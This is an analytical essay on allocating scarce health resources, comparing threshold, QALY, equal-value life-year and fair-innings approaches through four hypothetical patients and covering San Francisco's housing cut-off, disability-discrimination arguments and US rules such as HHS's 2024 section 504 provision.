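When there isn't enough for everyone, the head count disadvantages the people with the least. Suppose a better treatment would give A 40 more healthy years, so that A would die at 60 instead of 20. A would still fall short of 70, so under the head count the treatment would go to D, who would gain 9 QALYs. The head count could even justify taking QALYs from A to lift someone else over the threshold. *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* points out that Frankfurt's ranking conflicts with Adler's condition on transfers from the better off to the worse off.

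The shortfall rule is less extreme, but it also doesn't account for who bears the shortfall. With a threshold of 10, it ranks levels of 3, 9, 9 and 9 above levels of 5, 8, 8 and 8 because the total shortfall is 10 instead of 11, even though the worst-off person is at 3 instead of 5.

Defenders can say that the view was never only a head count. Yitzhak Benbaji's *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* (2005) observes that the doctrine has no canonical interpretation and can develop into several principles. Benbaji and Robert Huseby have both defended versions with more than one threshold, and Huseby's has a lower threshold at basic needs and a higher one at contentment. Suppose we set thresholds at 30 and 70 QALYs and give the lower one absolute priority. The head count now picks C, the only candidate who can cross 30. Under the shortfall rule, A and C tie at the lower threshold, since each would make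 up 6 QALYs there, and the higher threshold breaks the tie in favour of C. Cholewa's *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills* instead proposes one fixed threshold and another that depends on relative fairness, which moves the view towards egalitarianism.

Another option is to give more weight to larger shortfalls, for instance by squaring them before adding them up, as some measures of poverty do. Treating A would then reduce the total by 564, B by 364, C by 960 and D by 64, so C again has priority.

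C is also the prioritarian choice over a wide range of γ. This is expected, because each extra threshold with a finite weight adds a bend to the graph of g, and with enough bends the graph looks much like a prioritarian's smooth curve. Huseby (2017) reports Gustaf Arrhenius's suggestion that prioritarianism consists of many small shifts, which would make Shields's view, with its single shift, a minimal form of prioritarianism. Huseby finds this plausible but still classes Shields as a sufficientarian.

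Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, argues that sufficientarianism is distinct from prioritarianism. A prioritarian might use a threshold as a convenient tool, but a sufficientarian thinks the threshold gives us a separate reason to help the people below it. This difference affects an allocation system only if g has a feature that a smooth curve lacks, such as a jump at the threshold or a flat stretch above it. Health economists led by Wouters have suggested such a hybrid, with prioritarian weights, extra weight for people below the threshold, and a further bonus for lifting someone over it.

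With γ = 0.5, D's gain is worth half as much as C's, so the bonus for crossing the line changes the choice to D only if it is worth about as much as the 9 QALYs themselves. Few people would value crossing a line set at 70 QALYs that highly. A large bonus would be easier to defend for a threshold with real consequences, such as being able to breathe without a machine, although a good measure of well-being might already include most of it.

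### A cut-off score for housing

San Francisco uses a cut-off to ration housing for homeless people. Under coordinated entry, which began in 2018, applicants answer questions about their circumstances and receive a score. Those who score high enough get "housing referral status", which makes them eligible for a place. The city wanted something more objective than its previous policy of first come, first served. *A New Coordinated Entry* (2022), by the advocacy group Coalition on Homelessness, explains that families, single adults and young people each have their own minimum score, and that veterans have a lower minimum than other single adults.

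The line reflects the supply of housing rather than anyone's idea of enough. ProPublica's *San Francisco Rations Housing by Scoring Homeless People's Trauma* reports that the city tied it directly to the amount of housing available, and that roughly a third of the people who took the assessment qualified. The San Francisco Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing's *SF CE Evaluation Appendices and Quantitative Data* (2022) lists a notice of a "threshold adjustment" from February 2021 among the papers that evaluators reviewed. So an applicant's eligibility can change without any change in their needs.

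By any ordinary standard, people without a home do not have enough housing. About two-thirds of those assessed were therefore below a reasonable sufficiency threshold but did not meet the city's cut-off. The pass rate doesn't show how many of them missed by a point or two, which the city would need to know to tell how often a single answer decided the result. The system also gives priority to the most vulnerable people, whereas a head count would give priority to those who need only a little help to get into stable housing.

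Filling the vacant supportive housing would not have housed everyone who was homeless. Coda Story reports that 225 of about 7,755 supportive housing units were vacant and ready one February, while a 2019 survey had counted more than 8,000 homeless people. It also quotes Wilson, a longstanding critic who was once homeless in the city, as saying the system is designed "to keep them out". The city's *SF CE Evaluation Report* (2022) describes the purpose of coordinated entry as shortening homelessness by lowering barriers to help. A cut-off that most applicants fail is a barrier, but without more housing, a different scoring rule would mainly change who gets turned away.

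City officials were discussing an overhaul within three years of the launch. The Frisc's *SF Pledged in 2022 to Fix How It Houses Homeless Folks* found that many of the promised changes had spent years in committees without taking shape. The Frisc's *What's Behind the Slow Overhaul of How SF Moves Homeless People* reports that both officials and applicants call the system confusing and sometimes unfair. One applicant, Maria Zavala, enrolled with her husband and three children soon after they arrived from Honduras in 2023. Center for Health Journalism's *Who gets housing support in S.F.?* reports that the city connected the family with housing only after she held a press conference about her daughter's medical condition.

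## Does counting quality of life discriminate against disabled people?

A utilitarian who counts QALYs chooses B, who would live 14 more years, over C, who would live 20, because C has a disability and each of C's years counts as only 0.6 of a QALY. A utilitarian who counts plain life-years chooses C. C presumably wants to live just as much as B, so many disabled people think that a system that prefers B discriminates against C.

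The result depends on the weight. At a weight of 0.7, C's 20 years come to 14 QALYs, so at any higher weight even a utilitarian would treat C. It therefore matters a good deal who chose 0.6 and how they chose it.

### Where the weights come from

The EQ-5D is the most common questionnaire that researchers score with the public's valuations. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. DREDF's *Pharmaceutical Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021), a paper by an American disability-rights group, describes two ways of asking the public for these valuations. In a time trade-off, respondents choose between a longer life with a condition and a shorter one in full health. Someone who thinks 6 years in full health are as good as 10 years in C's condition gives that condition a weight of 6/10, or 0.6. In a standard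 gamble, respondents choose between living with the condition for certain and taking a treatment that will either restore full health or kill them. Someone who would accept the treatment only if it had at least a 60% chance of success also gives the condition a weight of 0.6. Cautious people demand better odds, so their answers reflect their attitude to risk as well as to the condition.

Most respondents have never lived in the health states they rate. According to HHS (1992), Oregon residents who had experienced a health problem rated it as less severe in a state survey than residents who had not. Healthy people may imagine the shock of losing an ability and overlook how well patients adapt, in which case the public's weights are too low. But patients may compare themselves with other patients, or have lowered their hopes because nothing better was available, in which case their ratings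 are too high. DREDF mainly blames the gap on a social attitude that treats disability as ill health. A survey that only records the gap can't show which explanation is right.

Switching to patients' weights would help some disabled people and hurt others. Suppose the public rates life with a condition at 0.6 and people who have it rate it at 0.85. Ten more years with the condition would then be worth 8.5 QALYs instead of 6. But a treatment that removed the condition for ten years would be worth 1.5 QALYs instead of 4, and a health service might stop paying for it. One organisation made a similar point to HHS while the department was writing its 2024 rule on disability discrimination, and HHS agreed that it should not require patients' weights.

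### Double jeopardy

Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, made the best-known version of the charge. He accepts that QALYs can help a doctor choose between two treatments for the same patient, since most people would prefer a shorter healthy life to a longer one in severe discomfort. But he argues that someone who would choose one healthy year over three uncomfortable ones for himself has not agreed to die so that a stranger can have the healthy year.

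Harris imagines two patients who both want to live as long as they can. If treated, one would survive an accident with paraplegia, and the other would have about five years of perfect health and then die. If the first patient's predicted quality of life is very poor, QALYs may favour the second. Harris calls this double jeopardy, because the accident disables the first patient and the disability then deprives them of the treatment that would have saved their life. But QALYs favour the second patient only if the first has a very low quality weight or would not survive long. At C's weight of 0.6, the accident victim would come first if they could expect to live more than about eight years and four months.

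Singer, McKie and colleagues, in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (1995), answered with the veil-of-ignorance argument that they also applied to Otto and Richard. Someone with an even chance of being B or C can expect 7 QALYs if the hospital treats B, 6 if it treats C, and 6.5 if it tosses a coin. A self-interested chooser would therefore want the hospital to treat B, even without any prejudice against disabled people. But this result depends on the weight given to C's condition. With the patients' 0.85, C would gain 17 QALYs, and the chooser could expect 8.5 if the hospital treats C. The veil-of-ignorance argument gives the chooser no basis for deciding between the public's rating and the patients'.

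Harris (1995), in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance*, maintained that QALYs were still vulnerable to his objection. A further rejoinder, *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*, identifies a deeper disagreement over whether some lives have greater value than others in allocation. Defenders of QALYs assume that they do, and Harris rejects this.

In a 2009 article for *The New York Times Magazine*, Singer presented critics with a dilemma. If life with quadriplegia is as good as life without it, curing quadriplegia has no health benefit. If life with quadriplegia is less good, extending the life of someone who has it produces less benefit. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* (Nielsen, 2025) discusses a good answer from Frances Kamm. If a person can only have a life at a quality of 0.5 and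 the alternative is death, she may want that life as much as she would want one at full quality. She might also risk her life for a cure. The value of a cure depends on how two possible lives compare, but her claim to be rescued depends on how much she would lose by dying.

However, the same reasoning seems to apply to length of life. A patient who can have only five more years may want them as much as she would have wanted ten. Nielsen points out that Kamm's argument therefore doesn't explain why a hospital may count years. Someone who relies on it alone would count only the number of lives saved, which leaves our four candidates tied.

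### Extending a life and easing a disability

Suppose C were going to live another 20 years anyway, and a treatment could remove the disability. The treatment would add 0.4 QALYs a year, or 8 in total. Saving C's life for 20 years without removing the disability would add 12, and doing both would add 20. If the weight were 0.3 instead of 0.6, removing the disability would add 14 QALYs and saving C's life only 6. A lower weight therefore gives disabled people less priority for treatments that keep them alive with their disability and more priority for treatments that ease it.

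DREDF argues that low weights for poor lung function contributed to an estimate that the cystic fibrosis drug Trikafta cost about $1.1 million per QALY. Those weights reduce the value of extra years with poor lungs, but they also increase the value of restoring lung function, which critics sometimes overlook. The drug's list price was over $300,000 a year, so it would have exceeded the usual American limits on cost per QALY even if every year of treatment had gained a full QALY.

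In *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?*, Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026) worked through five theoretical scenarios and found that the gap between disabled and non-disabled patients depended on how much the treatment changed quality and length of life. They then examined 11 published cost-effectiveness analyses of treatments for chronic diseases, including rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and kidney disease. In 9 of them, the disabled group gained more QALYs, had a lower cost per QALY, or had a treatment that was both cheaper and more effective than the alternative. The researchers conclude that QALYs do not appear to be inherently biased against disabled patients in these settings.

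This is useful evidence against the claim that QALYs always disadvantage disabled people. It is weaker evidence about Harris's charge, because he was concerned with treatments that keep patients alive without improving their disability, whereas treatments for these diseases often improve quality of life as well as extending life. A lower cost per QALY can also result from savings on other care, without any larger gain in health.

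Sedita, Klimchak and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, studied Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which causes progressive muscle weakness from childhood and early death. They found a pattern that looks much worse for disabled patients. Some of them work for Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells drugs for the disease and would benefit from methods that justify higher prices. They copied a model built by the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American organisation that assesses whether drug prices are reasonable. While patients can still walk, the model gives their quality of life a weight of 0.73 early in the disease and 0.64 later. The weight falls to 0.21 when they lose that ability and eventually to 0.18.

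The researchers imagined three drugs. The first delays both the disease's progression and death by ten years, the second delays only progression, and the third delays only death, so its patients spend the added years in the most advanced stage. The results below are for patients who start treatment at age five. The last column gives the highest yearly price that the health gain would justify at $100,000 per QALY, after allowing for changes in other medical costs.

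| What the drug delays | QALYs gained | Change in other medical costs | Highest justified price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression and death | 4.62 | +$81,317 | $18,911 |
| Progression only | 3.38 | −$109,694 | $29,338 |
| Death only | 0.88 | +$218,901 | −$6,506 |

When quality of life is counted, a drug that slows the disease and also keeps patients alive is worth less than one that only slows the disease. A drug that only delays death would not be cost-effective even if it were free.

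Sedita and colleagues present this as a shortcoming of QALY-based analysis, but the table suggests that the result also depends on which medical costs are counted. Delaying death never reduced QALYs, and the drug that delayed both progression and death gained the most. It ranked below the drug that slows only progression because living patients continue to need expensive care. At $100,000 per QALY, its health gain is worth $462,000, or about $381,000 after subtracting the extra costs. The drug that slows only progression produces health worth $338,000 and saves about $110,000, for a total of about $448,000. If the analysis left out other medical costs, the drug that delays both would rank higher.

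The low weights still matter a great deal for the drug that only delays death. After discounting, it adds 4.88 years of life, which come to only 0.88 QALYs at a weight of 0.18. At the general population's average weight of 0.851, the same years would come to 4.15 QALYs, and their value would easily exceed the cost of the extra care. Giving these patients' added years a low value and counting the care that keeps them alive as a cost of the drug both work against them, but an agency could change the first practice and keep the second.

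### Two replacements for the QALY

ICER's alternative is the equal-value life-year. In the version that Sedita and colleagues use, each added year counts as 0.851 for everybody, whatever its quality. Improvements in quality still count in the usual way during the years a patient would have lived anyway, so the drug that only slows progression scores 3.38 on both measures. In this version, DREDF's claim that the measure gives no value to better quality of life is true only of the added years.

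In 2020, the health economist Anirban Basu and two colleagues proposed another measure, Health Years in Total. It adds the years of life gained to the improvement in quality of life, and counts that improvement over the whole longer life, including the added years.

Suppose a disabled patient can expect 10 more years at a quality-of-life weight of 0.6. The table shows the gain from each of four treatments on each measure.

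| Result of treatment | QALYs | Equal-value life-years | Health Years in Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years at 0.6 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 10 years at 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 15 years at 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 10 years at 0.8, then 5 at 0.6 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

A patient in full health who gained five years would get 5 QALYs, 4.3 equal-value life-years or 5 Health Years in Total. So on both replacements for the QALY, five more years count the same for the disabled patient in the first row as for someone without a disability. C also ranks first among our four candidates on both measures, with a gain of 17.0 equal-value life-years to B's 11.9, and 20 Health Years in Total to B's 14.

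Equal-value life-years achieve this by treating the last two rows alike, although most patients would prefer the third row. They can also give a higher score to the option a patient wants less. A dying patient might have a choice between five years in full health and six years at a quality weight of 0.4. Compared with no treatment, the six years score 5.1 and the five healthy years score 4.3, but almost anyone would choose the five healthy years.

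Health Years in Total gives the last two rows different scores, but it also has an odd consequence. If a treatment saved C's life and removed the disability, it would score 20 for the years and 8 for the improvement, or 28 in all. Saving someone who had always been in full health and would live 25 more years would score only 25. C would therefore take priority over someone who would live five years longer in the same state of health, although one could say that the doctors would have done two good things for C and only one for the other patient.

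On both measures, the value of two treatments also depends on which comes first. Suppose our disabled patient gets one treatment that adds five years and another that raises the weight from 0.6 to 0.8. With equal-value life-years, the two treatments together score 7.3 if the life-extending one comes first and 6.3 if it comes second. With Health Years in Total, they score 8 and 7. With QALYs, they score 6 in either order. A drug's assessed value could therefore depend on whether regulators approved it before or after another drug for the same patients. These drawbacks arise mainly when an agency has to combine gains in length and quality, so a hospital that is only choosing whose life to extend will seldom face them.

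### Direct or indirect discrimination

Philosophers usually distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination treats people worse by explicit reference to their membership of a group. Nielsen calls a policy indirectly discriminatory if it does not do this but disadvantages the group out of proportion to the benefits for others. He thinks cost-effectiveness, as a principle, discriminates against disabled people, often indirectly.

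Economists can reply that nobody uses QALYs in the way critics fear. Agencies normally compare treatments for the same condition, use averages for large groups, and then offer an approved treatment to every patient who needs it. Nielsen accepts most of this as a description of current practice, but thinks the principle still needs defending. The reply is also much weaker for software that ranks individuals, because a system that multiplied each patient's forecast years by a personal quality weight would be using QALYs in the way critics fear.

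Such a system would come close to direct discrimination, even if its code never contained the word "disabled". The EQ-5D measures whether patients can walk about and look after themselves, and C's score would fall because C cannot. The disability lowers the score almost directly, whereas in the cost-based algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients, race was linked to scores through spending.

If we call it indirect discrimination, we have to judge whether the disadvantage is disproportionate. Treating B produces 2 more QALYs than treating C if we use the public's weight, but 3 fewer if we use the patients' weight of 0.85. Whether we judge the policy discriminatory therefore depends on whose valuations we use.

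Nielsen also separates discrimination based on length of life from discrimination based on quality of life. He imagines two treatments, each for a different group of ten patients. One patient in the first group is disabled, and five in the second are. Each treatment adds 20 years for a patient without a disability and 15 for a disabled patient, whose years each count as 0.8 of a QALY. The first treatment produces 192 QALYs and the second 160. Of the 32-QALY difference, 20 would remain if every year counted equally, because disabled patients gain fewer years. Only the other 12 come from the quality weight.

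Nielsen thinks it is easier to justify counting the 20 than the 12, because nobody has the authority to judge, from an impartial point of view, how much a disability reduces someone else's interest in living. More time, by contrast, serves whatever interest a person has. He compares the choice to giving a piano to one of two children who want it equally. If one could play it for ten years and the other for only one year, the first child has the better claim, and we can say so without judging who plays better.

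A critic will answer that time is valuable only because of what people can do with it. Nobody would think it urgent to extend a life of zero quality. Nielsen accepts that disabilities can be bad for people but denies that this shows their lives matter less to them. This is plausible for someone who values being alive, but less so for a permanently unconscious patient, who cannot value anything. So a hospital that followed Nielsen would probably still need to set some minimum quality of life.

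His argument supports choosing C over B, but only because C would live longer. If disability cut C's gain from 20 years to 13, B would rank first by life-years too. Removing the quality weights therefore doesn't help people whose disability shortens their lives, and they would still face Harris's double jeopardy.

### From Oregon to the 2024 federal rule

Americans have argued about this in law as well as philosophy. Around 1990, Oregon planned to extend Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, to more of its poor residents, and to pay for this by ranking treatments and no longer covering those at the bottom of the list. The plan needed federal approval, which Louis Sullivan, the health secretary, refused in August 1992, the month after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect.

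HHS (1992) objected that Oregon had based its ranking of treatments partly on a telephone survey about quality of life, and that the answers reflected stereotypes about disabled people. Oregon replied that the survey had little effect. But according to the state's own statistics, replacing every survey weight with 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places, and one by 161. HHS also objected that commissioners had adjusted the list by hand to favour treatments that restored patients' independence. It also questioned why the plan would cover liver transplants for most people with cirrhosis but not for those with alcoholic cirrhosis, since there appeared to be no medical reason for the difference. HHS told Oregon to redo the ranking without the survey, but accepted that the state could still ration care, for example by considering what treatments cost.

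By the following spring, the list contained 688 treatments, and 71 disability and other advocacy groups had written to President Clinton to oppose the plan (Education Week, *State News Roundup*, 1993). His administration approved the plan in March 1993 but asked for more changes (NASHP, *Breakthrough or Barrier?*). Oregon thus kept a ranked list, and the federal government objected mainly to how the state had valued health.

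Congress returned to the issue in section 1182 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, quoted in a letter from the asthma charity AAFA (2023). The section bars the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of treatments, from using a cost per QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for what is cost-effective or recommended. It also bars the health secretary from using such a threshold to decide coverage or payment in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly serves older people. The section restricts thresholds rather than QALYs as such, and it doesn't mention state Medicaid programmes or private insurers.

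The question arose for individual patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, disability groups complained to the civil rights office at HHS about state plans for rationing ventilators. Alabama withdrew old criteria that could have excluded people with severe intellectual disabilities. Tennessee's plan used a standard severity score that rated patients as sicker if they could not speak intelligibly, even if they had a speech impairment before they caught the virus. The state added a requirement to adjust the score for such patients. HHS later wrote that many of the algorithms in such plans were discriminatory because they excluded people with certain disabilities or considered factors such as long-term survival and how much treatment a patient would need.

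Utilitarian triage relies on forecasts of survival and of time on a ventilator. Nielsen thinks length of life is easier to defend than quality. HHS did not ban every forecast, but it warns that considering such factors "can be discriminatory", so a system can't avoid legal trouble simply by counting life-years instead of QALYs.

In 2024, HHS issued a rule under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. One provision, *Value assessment methods* (45 CFR 84.57), prohibits these organisations from using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny people equal access to a benefit or service. A hospital that used QALYs to choose B over C would probably violate this provision.

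Many organisations wanted the provision to cover quality of life as well, but HHS refused because measures that reward improvements in quality of life often help disabled people. The rule doesn't ban QALYs outright, and researchers can still use them. If a published study calculates a drug's value by several methods, a state Medicaid agency can generally use the figures that don't discount life extension, but it risks breaking the rule if it relies on figures that do.

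HHS also rejected the common defence that QALYs are only one step in a longer decision. Another common defence is that QALYs often give a treatment a higher value than a count of life-years would, because they include improvements in quality of life. HHS rejected this too, because it held that a benefit in one part of the calculation does not excuse a discount in another. It added that an organisation can comply with this provision and still break the law if its algorithms or AI systems discriminate against disabled people in other ways.

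The provision appears to have survived a challenge to the rule in 2026. Texas and other states asked a federal court to strike down the whole rule, mainly because it requires serving disabled people in the community rather than in institutions. The government stopped defending that requirement. The *Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* from Texas, Alaska, Florida and HHS (2026) lists the passages the parties agreed to remove, and 84.57 is not among them. The court approved the settlement on 23 September. A joint statement by DREDF and other groups, *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government's Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026), says the order doesn't affect the rest of the rule. HHS has changed other parts of the same regulations. Its *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave organisations more time to make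 websites and apps accessible, and a proposal from HHS (2025), since finalised, concerned gender dysphoria.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is factual, because we don't know how often real decisions resemble the choice between B and C. Researchers could extend the work of Ma and colleagues by separating treatments that extend life from those that ease disability, and by including people whose disability is unrelated to the disease being treated. They would also need to report health gains separately from cost savings. A hospital could test its own system more quickly by recalculating past rankings with every quality weight set to 1, much as Oregon's statisticians did with 0.5. If almost nobody's place changed, the hospital could drop the weights with little loss of total health.

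Better evidence could also narrow the gap between the public's ratings and patients' ratings. Researchers could ask people to rate a condition before they develop it and again several years later, using the same questions. If people say they had misjudged the condition, the public's weights contain a mistake. If they have begun to use the scale differently, or have stopped hoping for things they still value, the case for using patients' weights is weaker.

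But suppose everyone agreed that C's weight was 0.6. Harris would still say that C's life counts for as much as B's, and Singer would still say that treating B does more good. *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, an essay on rationing and discrimination, asks whether society should make large sacrifices in total health to meet the objection. In our example the sacrifice is small, since treating C instead of B produces 2 fewer QALYs. If C's weight were 0.1, it would produce 12 fewer, and some people who now favour C would change their minds. Asking them at what weight they would do so tells us more about what they believe than asking whether all lives have equal value, because almost everyone says yes to that.

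## Should the young come first?

Young patients usually have more years ahead of them, so a rule that maximises total benefit will often favour them. It does so only when they gain more and the system counts the extra years, which critics say the United Kingdom's liver score does not do properly. A, who is 20, is the youngest of our four candidates but would gain just 6 years, so a utilitarian would choose B, who is 50. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, describes a case where a treatment would give 20 more years to either a 35-year-old or a 50-year-old. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer the younger patient, so that preference needs a non-utilitarian argument.

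The usual reason for favouring a younger candidate over a 50-year-old is that the 50-year-old has already had more life. This is called the fair-innings argument, after a batter's turn in cricket. Its supporters disagree about how to count an innings and why it matters, and their versions favour different candidates.

### Seventy years as a fair share

The best-known version of the argument for putting the young first comes from Harris (1985), a critic of using age. In *The Value of Life*, he starts from his view that everyone has an equal interest in going on living. Someone with six months left may want those months as much as another person wants forty years. If a fire trapped a class of students and rescuers could save only some of them, it would seem wrong to call for the youngest first.

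But Harris also sees something unfair when a person who has had a long and happy life takes a place from someone who has had much less. The fair-innings argument addresses this by setting a reasonable lifespan, say 70 years. Everyone younger than that has an equal claim to a chance of reaching it. Any later years are a bonus, which society may withhold when it needs the resources to help others reach 70.

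This is a sufficientarian idea, but it differs from the head count, which favoured D because only D could cross a threshold of 70. In Harris's version, a person's claim weakens once they cross the threshold. He would toss a coin between a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old, since both are below it. All four of our candidates are under 70, so they would draw lots.

Harris himself points out that a 30-year-old could call 40 years a generous innings. If fairness favours a 40-year-old over an 80-year-old, it seems to favour the 30-year-old over the 40-year-old too, and the younger patient would always have priority. One reply is that a fair innings is the time people normally need for a full life. If most people need seven minutes to run a mile, a runner who gets four minutes has no fairer a chance of finishing than one who gets three. Harris thinks this reply is only partly right, because people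 also value the years they have had, even if they don't live a full life.

He ends with a deliberately vague rule. When a hospital cannot save everyone, it may favor patients whom no reasonable person would call old over those who are clearly old or nearly so. In doubtful cases, it should choose at random. D, who is 62, would probably be included in the random selection.

### Innings in years or in QALYs

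In 1997 the health economist Alan Williams proposed a version of the fair innings argument without a sharp threshold. *The Ideas and Influence of Alan Williams* (Mason and Towse 2008) describes him as a lifelong egalitarian who thought fairness could justify discriminating against older people who had had their fair innings. Williams wanted to reduce inequality in lifetime health, so he gave more weight to health gains for people whose expected lifetime health fell further below the norm. That expectation includes the years a patient would have without treatment, so a young person with a minor complaint gets no extra weight just for being young.

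One simple weight that behaves in this way is

weight = (N / L)^γ,

where L is the number of QALYs the patient can expect over a whole life without the treatment, N is the normal number, and γ is inequality aversion. Williams's motive was egalitarian, but weights like these work much like a prioritarian's.

Our candidates will all die now without treatment, so L is what each has had so far. The table sets γ at 1 and scales the weights so that B's is 1.

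| Candidate | QALYs gained | Weight, innings in years | Weighted gain | Weight, innings in QALYs | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2.50 | 15.0 | 2.50 | 15.0 |
| B | 14 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 1.00 | 14.0 |
| C | 12 | 1.25 | 15.0 | 2.08 | 25.0 |
| D | 9 | 0.81 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 7.3 |

C has lived 40 years but had only 24 QALYs, so C ties with A if we count innings in years but is well ahead if we count them in QALYs. The measure also matters at other values of γ. Counting in years puts B first when γ is 0.5 and A first when γ is 2, while counting in QALYs puts C first in both cases.

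Counting innings in years and gains in QALYs is especially hard on C, because it treats C's past years as fully healthy and discounts C's future years. If we counted both in plain years, C would again score 25. A hospital could easily mix the two measures by accident, since dates of birth are much easier to find than past quality of life.

Williams acknowledged that a fair-innings rule could disadvantage old people more than maximising health would, because its weights add to the advantage the young already get from their longer life expectancy.

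### Planning over one's own life

Harris and Williams both compare what different people have had. Daniels (1983), in *Justice between Age Groups*, starts instead from a single life. He imagines someone with a fixed lifetime allowance of health care who has to decide in advance how to spread it. That person might sensibly reserve expensive life-extending treatments for the earlier years, to improve the chance of reaching a normal lifespan. The savings could pay for more help with daily life in old age.

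Daniels compares two schemes. Under one, nobody over 70 can have dialysis, bypass surgery or similar treatments, but the health service can afford to develop all of them for younger patients. Under the other, only medical need counts, but the service can afford just one of these treatments, or has to ration several by lottery. A prudent planner could well choose the first scheme. Daniels thinks an age limit differs from a limit by race or sex because the same person is first young and then old, so the scheme moves resources between stages of a life rather than from one person to another. To keep planners impartial, he suggests that they choose without knowing their age, health or family circumstances.

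The argument depends on prudence rather than on special concern for people who have had less. If our four candidates represented risks a planner might face at different ages, a planner who wanted the most expected QALYs would reserve the treatment for B's case, as a utilitarian would. Only a planner who particularly wanted to avoid an early death would reserve it for A's case.

It also applies best to rules that last a lifetime. If a health service introduces an age limit this year, a 75-year-old who needs dialysis loses the treatment without having had better care in youth. Brauer (2009), in *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels' Just health*, explains that Daniels's later work depends on separating fairness between age groups from fairness between people born at different times, and the 75-year-old's complaint is about the latter.

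Another worry is that a prudent planner might leave almost nothing for old age. Daniels suggests that planners would want to protect a normal range of opportunities at every stage of life, which would limit how little they could leave for old age. In *Justice Between Age Groups*, Jecker (2013) objects to his approach but says it still dominated scholarly debate thirty years later.

### The complete-lives system

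Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel propose a "complete lives system" in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*. It gives weight to youth, prognosis and the number of lives saved, and uses lotteries to choose between similar patients. In a public health emergency, it also gives priority to people who can help save others, such as workers who make vaccines.

On the resulting curve, a patient's chance of treatment rises through childhood, is highest between about 15 and 40, and then falls. Younger people have had less life, which strengthens their claim. But adolescents have received years of care and education, and have formed plans that they need a longer life to carry out. Infants have not, so the paper treats the death of a 20-year-old as worse than the death of a two-month-old. It counts the investment that people of a given age are entitled to have received, so a poor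 adolescent has the same priority as a rich one.

A is within the favoured range but would die at 26, and the system gives less priority to young people who cannot live a complete life. C is at the upper end of the range and would live to 60. The paper also rejects the idea that a disabled person must value an extra year less. C therefore seems the most likely choice, but nobody can calculate this, because the curve has no numbers on its vertical axis and the paper explains only in general terms how to balance the principles. It calls the system a framework rather than an algorithm. The paper suggests that the system may apply more widely, but develops it for life-saving goods that are always scarce, such as donor hearts.

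### Old people who have had less

The most common objection to putting the young first is that it is age discrimination. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel answer that everyone who is 65 was once 25. They think it would be ageist to treat 65-year-olds worse because of a stereotype, but not because they have already had more years of life.

This answer assumes that older people have had more of what matters. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, accepts for the sake of argument that fairness concerns whole lives, but thinks old age is a poor guide to how well a life has gone. He compares a person whose health is worth 0.95 QALYs a year with one whose health is worth 0.6. At 90, the first has had 85.5 QALYs and the second 54, a total the first reached by age 57. So a rule that put everyone over 70 last would turn away some people who have had fewer QALYs than the middle-aged patients it helped,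 often because of poverty or discrimination.

Age is a much better guide for children, since someone who dies at 2 has had very little life, whatever their background. Davies concludes that a health service might fairly give extra priority to the young but should not give lower priority to the old. These policies differ because middle-aged patients rank with the old under the first and with the young under the second.

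Persad and Joffe (2021), in *Allocating scarce life-saving resources*, defend priority for younger patients because disadvantaged people are more likely to face death early. Davies quotes their figure that 78% of Americans under 21 who died of COVID-19 belonged to minorities. On this argument, an age rule can reduce disparities without the use of anyone's race or income. Davies replies that disadvantage also makes lives worse without shortening them, and that an age rule adds to the injustice suffered by people who reach old age after a hard life.

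An age rule also doesn't help a patient from a short-lived group who is competing with someone of the same age. Two 50-year-olds have both had 50 years, even if one comes from a group with a life expectancy of 73 and the other from a group with a life expectancy of 78. Williams's weights could distinguish between them when the treatment isn't life-saving, but only by using group averages to estimate how long each will live.

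The hospital would then have to decide which groups to use. In England, the gap in life expectancy between men and women almost disappears when it is measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Williams points out that social class is different, because the classes with shorter lives also have worse health while alive. Counting innings in QALYs would therefore strengthen the case for extra weight by class and nearly eliminate the case for extra weight by sex.

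### Plans, investments and stages of life

Adding up years treats a year at 8, at 30 and at 80 as interchangeable, although people do different things at those ages. One response is to define a complete life by its stages, such as having a career, raising children and enjoying retirement. Davies objects that people reach these stages at different ages and that some don't want them. A hospital could ask patients whether their lives felt complete, but it could hardly do this in an emergency, and the answers would not support any general age limit.

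Others think priority should depend on how much people have invested in their lives and not yet enjoyed. Savulescu recounts Peter Singer's comparison with a mountaineer, who would lose little by cancelling a trip while it was still a vague idea or by cutting it short on the way home, but a great deal by turning back just below the summit. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly thought an adolescent's death was worse than an infant's because it frustrates more plans and attachments. Savulescu suggests that, on arguments of this kind, the lives of people in their thirties or forties have the greatest value.

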